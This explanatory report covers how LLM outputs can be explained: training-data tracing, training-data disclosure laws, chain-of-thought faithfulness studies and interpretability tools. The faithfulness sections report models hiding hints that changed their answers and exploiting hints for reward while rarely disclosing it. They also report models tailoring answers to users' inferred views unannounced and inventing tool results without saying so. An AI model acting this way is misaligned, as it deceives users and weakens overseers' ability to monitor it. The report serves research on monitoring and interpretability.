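5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the question and the reply, using BM25.

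Step 2 can favour a short phrase of rare words over a longer phrase of common ones. Multiplying the frequencies of three words that each make up 1 in 50 tokens gives 1 in 125,000, while two words that each make up 1 in 100,000 give 1 in 10 billion. The search is fast because the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. On 98 conversations, with replies averaging 458 tokens, it took about 4.5 seconds per reply.

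A user can click on a highlighted phrase to read the matching document, often with a link to the original web page. For example, when the model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found documents with the same words. The matches vary in relevance. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. Suppose the tool highlights "heartburn that lasts more than three weeks" and shows a forum post containing those words. The model may have learned the phrase from that post, or it may have learned to write such phrases from thousands of similar texts and would have produced this one without the post. If the chatbot had retrieved a web page with the same words, it could have copied them from the prompt.

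A document can also influence a reply without sharing any phrase with it, for instance by giving the same advice in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a related weakness in how OLMoTrace traces code. When the researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace could still match very short extracts but often failed to rank the true source first for extracts longer than 15 tokens.

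### What companies disclose about training data

OLMoTrace works on OLMo because the Allen Institute makes the training data available. Influence functions also need the model's parameters. Outsiders can't use either method when a company keeps the data and parameters private, but the company could run both methods itself and show users the results. Developers can also build tracing into a model, as with Steerling-8B.

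The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must name large public datasets, describe the company's use of user data and AI-generated data, and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped, or a smaller number for small companies. The maximum fine for noncompliance is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

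The health service could learn from a summary that a company had scraped its website, but not whether a particular page was in the training data, because companies don't have to list individual works or the exact mix of sources. They also don't have to list documents that a chatbot retrieves while answering, although the Commission notes that these may significantly influence outputs. So the health service could not use even a perfect summary to trace the heartburn advice to a document.

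Many of the required summaries appear to be missing. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from August 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summaries as of March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. By December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack a required one.

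The lab grades summaries for transparency and usefulness, using the 242 criteria from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+, and two small models from the French company Pleias got A+ for both. These grades are the lab's judgement, and the AI Office may interpret the law's requirements differently.

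The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives some reasons for the low grades. Most companies said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. At that time, the lab had found no company that named the specific websites it crawled. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

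A similar California law, AB 2013, has required disclosures since January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law covers 12 topics, including the sources of datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material, but doesn't expressly require a list of individual works. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to block enforcement against it, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech and exposes trade secrets. The court had not published a decision by late November 2026. OpenAI's disclosure under the law names broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, so an illustrator could not tell from it whether OpenAI had trained a model on one of her drawings.

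## Can a model explain its own output?

The woman with heartburn could ask the chatbot why it told her to see a doctor. The reply would be a self-explanation, which is a model's account of its own output. She doesn't need access to the model's internals, the answer comes in plain language, and she can follow up by asking whether the advice would be the same after three days.

Researchers like self-explanations too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, 17 of 27 do.

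A user looking for an explanation might read one of three texts. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it. A rationale that the user requests afterwards can't influence the answer, although it may still describe the causes correctly. Many products show a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full version. The summary can omit a crucial sentence, so it can mislead the user even when the chain of thought is faithful.

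### The hint test

The most common test of chain-of-thought faithfulness plants a known cause in the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. Pick a wrong option at random, say D, and add a hint that points to it, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
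3. Ask the question again.
4. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to D.
5. Have another language model read the reasoning and judge whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 140 of them, the rate is 70%.

The approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. In one version, the correct option had the same letter in all of the prompt's worked examples. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for new questions, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*,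 this result rules out a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that had such training. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the length of an explanation doesn't show that it is complete.

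Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found higher acknowledgement rates, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost double Anthropic's figure for the same model. To explain this gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

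The judging rule matters, as Young showed by scoring the same cases in two ways. In one, a judge model decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and accepted any match. Three judge models then decided the remaining cases.

| Hint | Judge model | Word search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 36% | 69% |
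| A professor believes this is the answer | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 70% | 60% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got the answer from a stolen key | 79% | 88% |

If the reasoning mentions the professor, appears to work through the problem independently and then arrives at D, it would pass the word search, but the judge could fail it. It is hard to say which verdict is right because nobody knows how much the professor's opinion influenced that answer.

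Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that users see. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but final answers may omit the hint simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

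### Hints that a model finds for itself

Chatbots increasingly read a user's emails, notes and past conversations, so material outside the question may influence their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, tested this on 15 open-weight models, including several released in 2026. They asked the models about disputed matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added a cue to the user's views. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as browser history, from which the model had to infer that preference.

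They then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is stricter than checking for a mention. Their main measure is

unreported tailoring = F × (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision. If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning admits this in 60% of them, unreported tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

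All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. Unreported tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common for cues from tools. For example, the heartburn chatbot might search the woman's notes, find several complaints about doctors, and suggest a pharmacist instead. These results suggest that its reasoning is least likely to mention the complaints' influence in this situation, where she is also least likely to guess it.

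Some of the unreported tailoring may be coincidence. Gema and colleagues tested cues for both sides of every question, so a model that ignored the cues and always took a side would still match about half of them. The observed rates were 43–58%. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model stayed uncommitted when given no cue, but a model can be uncommitted in one run and take a side in the next.

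They also tested whether another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could detect the tailoring. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would rank the tailored one higher 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the reasoning added only one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

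If the reasoning omits a hint that changed the answer, the explanation is incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that it may still be faithful in what it does state, because any short text has to leave out most of a large network's computation. For example, a hint might lead the model to write an argument for D, and the argument might then lead it to answer D. The argument would be a cause of the answer, even though it doesn't explain why the model argued for D.

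They tested small models on cases that had failed the hint test. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, and in one setting it did so in 60%. The reasoning therefore affected some of the answers. They also found that reasoning which never mentioned a hint could still carry part of the hint's effect on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many reasoning texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint. If 2 of 10 texts mention it, the chance that a random 3 of them include a mention is

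1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) ≈ 0.53

With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts hardly helped. Even a 90% chance over 16 attempts is possible when most explanations omit the hint. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time, but a user who read only one would find no mention 87% of the time.

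The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is sound, but an incomplete explanation can still omit what the user most needs to know. If the chatbot recommends a pharmacist because the woman complained about doctors, and its explanation gives only true facts about antacids, it doesn't tell her that her complaints led to the recommendation.

### Predicting the model's next answer

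Another test is whether an explanation helps a reader predict how the model will answer related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) called this counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In one real case, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but when asked about pork belly, it said that would not be hard to find there.

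Suppose the heartburn chatbot explains that it recommended a doctor because the symptom had lasted more than two weeks. A reader predicts its advice for five altered messages, first without the explanation and then with it:

| Altered message | Guess without explanation | Guess with explanation | Actual advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weeks | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| Three days | Doctor | No doctor | No doctor |
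| Ten days, after spicy meals | Doctor | No doctor | No doctor |
| Three weeks, aged 70 | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| Three days, aged 70 | Doctor | No doctor | Doctor |

The reader gets three of five right without the explanation and four of five with it. The last row shows that age also matters, which the explanation left out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

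(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

The explanation therefore removed half the reader's errors. A score of 0 would mean it did not help, and a negative score would mean it misled the reader.

Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover, and five language models served as the readers. Every model's explanations improved the readers' accuracy. The gains ranged from 4 to 11 percentage points and removed 11–37% of the errors.

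However, 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, which contradicted that principle. They exposed the contradiction by asking a second question, without using a hint.

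Each model answered each question only once, so some of these failures may reflect random sampling rather than a bad explanation. Repeating each question would distinguish the two and probably lower the share of misleading explanations. Chance seems less likely in this example because Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

An explanation can also pass the test for the wrong reason. One that lists sensible signs of heart disease would help a reader predict any competent model's answers, whether or not it describes the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore compared self-explanations with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were more useful, even when the other models were stronger.

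Whether an explanation comes before or after the answer seems to matter little for predicting a model's answers. Chen and colleagues found that chain of thought did not do substantially better than rationales written afterwards. With either, readers' predictions were right about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict answers. For the stronger of their two model judges, accuracy rose by 15 points with chain of thought and 16 with later rationales. These studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, so the result may not hold for models trained extensively to reason. Still, it suggests that an explanation that played no part in producing an answer can describe the model's habits fairly well.

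### When the model needs its reasoning

Barez and colleagues make a broader case against treating chain of thought as an explanation. For it to count as one, they require that each step be sound, that the answer depend on it, and that the text include the relevant causes. Models fail all three requirements. One miscalculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the correction. Others have solved competition problems through steps that make no sense, or described the addition method taught in school when their internal computation worked differently. A reader who followed these texts literally would not reach the model's answer, so some of the computation must have happened outside the written steps.

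METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a chain of thought needn't record everything to be useful for monitoring a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the text to mention it. But if the model has to work through a hint to use it, that work should appear on the scratchpad.

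To test this, METR chose maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, and added clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from the answer itself to puzzles, such as a note that gives the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B could each solve each clue without writing any reasoning.

In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint test. When METR checked whether the text said that the model was using a clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. For example, a model might calculate 7 + 8 × 2 exactly as the clue instructs but attribute the numbers to a dream.

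METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had used one. o3 correctly flagged 99% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96% of those that did not. Even for the simplest clues, it flagged 99% on average. But if one run in a thousand used a clue, there would be about 38 false alarms for every real case.

This is far better than the 71–73% in the study by Gema and colleagues, and the tasks may explain why. METR's models could not solve the problems honestly, so a correct answer without a proper derivation looks suspicious. Advice on a disputed question has no such derivation, so its absence would not raise suspicion. METR also used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and concedes that this could have made them mention the clues more often.

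*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes evidence that reasoning text influences the answer more when a problem needs more computation and when developers have trained the model to reason. Larger models without that training often don't rely on their reasoning text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding that models may keep writing out reasoning long after their answer is fixed, in which case the later text doesn't contribute to the answer.

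Barez and colleagues and METR disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete chain of thought can be informative, and mainly object to relying on it without further checks. METR also warns against taking it at face value. A chain of thought is more informative when the model could not have produced the answer without it, and when the influence being checked for takes some reasoning to act on.

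By that standard, the reasoning text in the heartburn reply is weak evidence of why the model gave its advice, because a model can recommend a doctor in one step and can pick up on a complaint about doctors just as easily. If it had to calculate a child's dose of medicine from her weight, the syrup's strength and a daily maximum, it would be more likely to need the steps it wrote. A wrong step would then be a good place to look for the cause of a wrong dose.

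### Making self-explanations more accurate

Gema and colleagues found that instructing models to explain themselves better did not reliably help. They told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to say how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between how well models reported cues from tools and cues from users on seven of the 15 models, and widened it on four. On four of the seven, it did so mainly because the models became worse at reporting cues from users. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably help either.

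Training is the other option, but choosing what to reward is difficult. According to Young's summary of Anthropic's 2025 study, rewarding correct answers made reasoning only modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Rewarding explanations that people like may not work, because Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible an explanation was and how well it predicted the model's behaviour. Zaman and Srivastava warn against training models to mention hints, because the models could learn to pass the hint test without describing their reasoning any better.

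A more direct approach is to reward agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Young cites work by Wang and colleagues in which this kind of training narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning. Simulatability could also serve as a reward, because developers can compare each prediction with what the model does. But a chatbot that claims to follow a two-week rule could earn this reward by starting to follow it, which would make the explanation accurate but worsen the advice for a 70-year-old patient who should see a doctor sooner.

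How much any training can achieve depends on what a model can know about itself. Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage of self-explanations over other models' explanations as a sign of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information that an outside observer lacks. They may be right, but the advantage could also arise because the same training and habits shape both the model's answer and its explanation. When a model explains why it recommended a doctor, it may cite the considerations that usually affect its answers, without observing the computation that produced this one.

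Predicting behaviour therefore can't show whether a model reports its internal states. A direct test requires creating a known state inside the model, for example by strengthening the activity that represents "persistent symptom", and checking whether the model's account changes to match. This requires white-box access, so the woman can't run the test by asking the chatbot more questions.

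## What can be learned by looking inside the model?

As a language model processes the woman's message, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These encode what the model has computed so far, but nobody can tell by reading several thousand values like 0.31 and −1.07 that they represent heartburn.

One approach is to look at single neurons, the units in the network that each produce one number, but the results are often confusing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so the picture could show either when the neuron was active. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers have built several tools to recover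 the concepts, all of which require white-box access.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes in activations and returns the probability that a particular concept is present. To build one for "persistent symptom", an engineer could label a thousand messages by whether the symptom has lasted for weeks, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. Training then finds weights w and a constant b for the formula

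p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations and w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. With just two activations, h = (1.5, 0.5), and with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the sum w · h + b is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

Probes take little compute, but each one detects only the concept the engineer chose, and the model may not use that concept. To find out whether it does, the engineer can shift the activations in the direction that lowers the probe's score and see whether the chatbot stops recommending a doctor.

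Probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks that have learned nothing and whose parameters are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a probe may well find "heartburn" there. Engineers can guard against this by training the same probe on a random network and checking how much better it does on the real one.

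### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds concepts without labels. It takes in activations and returns a short list of active features, each with a strength. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers hope that it corresponds to a concept. An encoder computes the strengths, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activations. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

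‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ), where ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

The symbols have these meanings:

- h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the reconstruction.
- ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
- fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is never negative and is usually zero.
- dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with a length of 1, and c is a constant list of numbers.
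- n is the number of features, usually much larger than the number of activations.
- λ sets the penalty for using features. A higher λ gives shorter lists and worse reconstructions.

Suppose h = (3, 4), c is zero, and the autoencoder has features for "heartburn", with direction (1, 0), "three weeks", with direction (0, 1), and "persistent heartburn", with direction (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild h exactly from 3 units of "heartburn" and 4 of "three weeks", or from 5 units of "persistent heartburn". If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. This shortens the description but doesn't show that the model treats persistent heartburn as one concept.

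The features come without names. Researchers label them by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly.

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly on several practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples, and the team gave basic research on them a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no consistent gain from adding them to simpler methods for detecting concepts. Simple methods also did about as well as sparse autoencoders at finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data.

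Probes are better for finding a known concept, because someone can supply labelled examples. An autoencoder should be more useful for finding a concept that nobody thought to look for, but its success at this is harder to score.

Cammarata doubts that networks need this untangling, though he calls his view a working hypothesis. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, were easy to interpret. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons in language models detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

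### Attribution graphs

Probes and autoencoders find concepts but don't show how the model gets from one to the next. An attribution graph is an attempt to do that for one prompt and one output token. It is a diagram of the features that led to the token, with arrows for their effects on each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it as follows:

1. Train a readable substitute for the parts of the network that process information at each token position. The substitute is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it has to reproduce what those parts compute.
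2. Run the prompt and record the active features. Add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the substitute and the original.
3. Calculate each arrow by multiplying the source feature's activity by the strength of its connection to the target. Keep the model's attention, which moves information between tokens, as it was in the original run.
4. Remove the least important features and arrows. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%.
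5. Group related features by hand and label the groups.
6. Suppress or replace features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

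### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. The graph showed that the model estimated the size of the sum and worked out its last digit separately. For the estimate, a feature for adding a number near 57 led to one for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which led to one for a sum near 92. For the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

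When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described using the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same features as before. The researchers think the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a different process.

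To test whether the feature for 6 and 9 affects the output, the researchers used a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The same feature was active there, and the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, so the last digit again depends on 6 + 9. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the feature also changed the prediction, mostly through its effect on later features.

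This confirms that the feature helps to set the last digit, even in a text that doesn't look like arithmetic. But the swap alone can't rule out the school method, which also adds 6 and 9. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 carry a 1, so the school method would also give 1998. The case against the school method therefore depends on the features for the rough estimate. A pair with no carry, such as 1 + 2, would be a better test. If that pair were swapped into 36 + 59, the school method would give 83, while combining an estimate of 92 with a last digit of 3 would give 93.

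### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They say that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the substitute works without error nodes. In a small 18-layer model, the best substitute agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. They left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, so the match on ordinary text may be better. Adding error nodes makes the outputs match exactly on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret those nodes.

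The graphs also don't explain why the model's attention goes to particular words. A graph of the heartburn reply might show that information about "three weeks" reached the word "doctor", but not why the model drew on that phrase rather than "most days".

Even when a substitute gives exactly the same outputs as the original, Ameisen and colleagues warn, it may use different mechanisms. A simple example shows how several circuits can fit the same behaviour. A chatbot might follow either of these rules:

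- Recommend a doctor if the symptom is persistent or the patient is over 60.
- Recommend a doctor unless the symptom is recent and the patient is 60 or younger.

The two rules give the same advice to every patient, so questioning the chatbot can't show which one it uses. But a network could either recommend a doctor in response to warning signs or do so by default unless reassuring signs suppress the recommendation. An engineer could tell these apart by suppressing every feature about duration and age. A network that relies on warning signs would stop recommending a doctor, while one with a default would recommend a doctor to everyone. Lindsey and colleagues found a default of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for being unable to answer are active unless something familiar, such as a famous name, suppresses them.

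Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence can single out one explanation. Meloux and colleagues consider it critical to explaining why interpretability research produces false discoveries. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. More than one explanation can also be true at once, since Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work in almost every prompt they studied.

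### Turning activity into text

A natural language autoencoder takes in the activations for one token and returns a written description of them. To make one, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy writes a description z of the activations h. The other uses only z to produce ĥ(z), a reconstruction of h. Training minimises the average reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

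They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error using the descriptions) / (average error when always guessing the mean activations)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and using the descriptions gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The versions for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions missed 20–40% of the variation. The objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable largely by first training both copies on ordinary summaries.

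The descriptions have helped explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to messages written entirely in English. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

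Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the output. Claude was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to make it about a mouse, and converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, sometimes with clumsy results.

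Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive behind a model's strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data that caused the habits, the auditor succeeded only 12–15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The descriptions can also contain invented details. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several tokens. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the prompt, which a reader can compare with the prompt itself.

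Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the errors in descriptions of the small model Qwen3-8B by adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones near the end of training. Applying both throughout training made the descriptions vague. Longer training kept improving reconstruction but had mixed effects on the descriptions, which became less likely, for example, to mention a plausible method for a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that descriptions may omit details useful to an auditor if those details don't help much with reconstruction.

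They also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Performance did not improve after early training, whatever they changed. In another study they cite, several tools for reading activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The title of one critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), sums up the concern. A description that mentions a persistent symptom wouldn't show that "three weeks" changed the advice the woman received. Changing those words and asking again several times would be a better test, and wouldn't require access to the activations.

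### Anthropic's change of direction

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them down into readable parts. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety within 18 months. Fully understanding networks has proved difficult, but translating their internal activity into text is proving tractable.

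One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. He thinks this makes it more urgent to develop and use monitors that inspect activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls "pragmatic interpretability".

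Both teams were deciding how to spend their time, and neither decision shows that complete understanding is impossible. The newer tools also have practical problems. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each set of activations, so running it on every token of a long conversation takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions needed by averaging activations over as many as 256 neighbouring tokens. Moderate averaging made it easier to spot a fabrication that ran through a whole passage, but harder to find a secret word that mostly showed up at one point.

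### What an ordinary user gets

The woman can't look inside the heartburn chatbot, but she can try some of these tools on other models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, has a public demo that turns the activations of open-weight models into text. It also hosts a demo of a tool that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) developed to list the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

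She could type in her question and look for signs of "persistent symptom". But unless her chatbot runs on the same model, she would learn about a different system. She would also need to know that the descriptions can contain invented details. Attribution graphs require more skill, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even their interactive viewer takes some time to learn.

For now, she is more likely to benefit indirectly, when developers use the tools to find and fix faults such as the unwanted replies in Russian. A company could also use them to generate warnings. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, then studied the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggested that the model represented the result as fake. A chatbot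 could turn such a signal into a plain notice that part of a reply may be made up, which the woman would need no training to understand. But the test results varied so much between training runs that a company would first have to find out how often the notice was wrong.

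## Can a generative model be built to be understandable from the start?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are all applied to a finished network that nobody trained to be readable. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release someone on bail, should rely on models simple enough to follow, instead of black boxes explained afterwards. A post-hoc explanation has to differ from the model somewhere, because an explanation that matched it everywhere could replace it. A judge who reads the explanation can't tell where it differs.

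Many researchers assume that readable models perform worse. Rudin called this trade-off a myth, at least for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of previous arrests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the company Guide Labs, nevertheless cites her among the sources of the concern.

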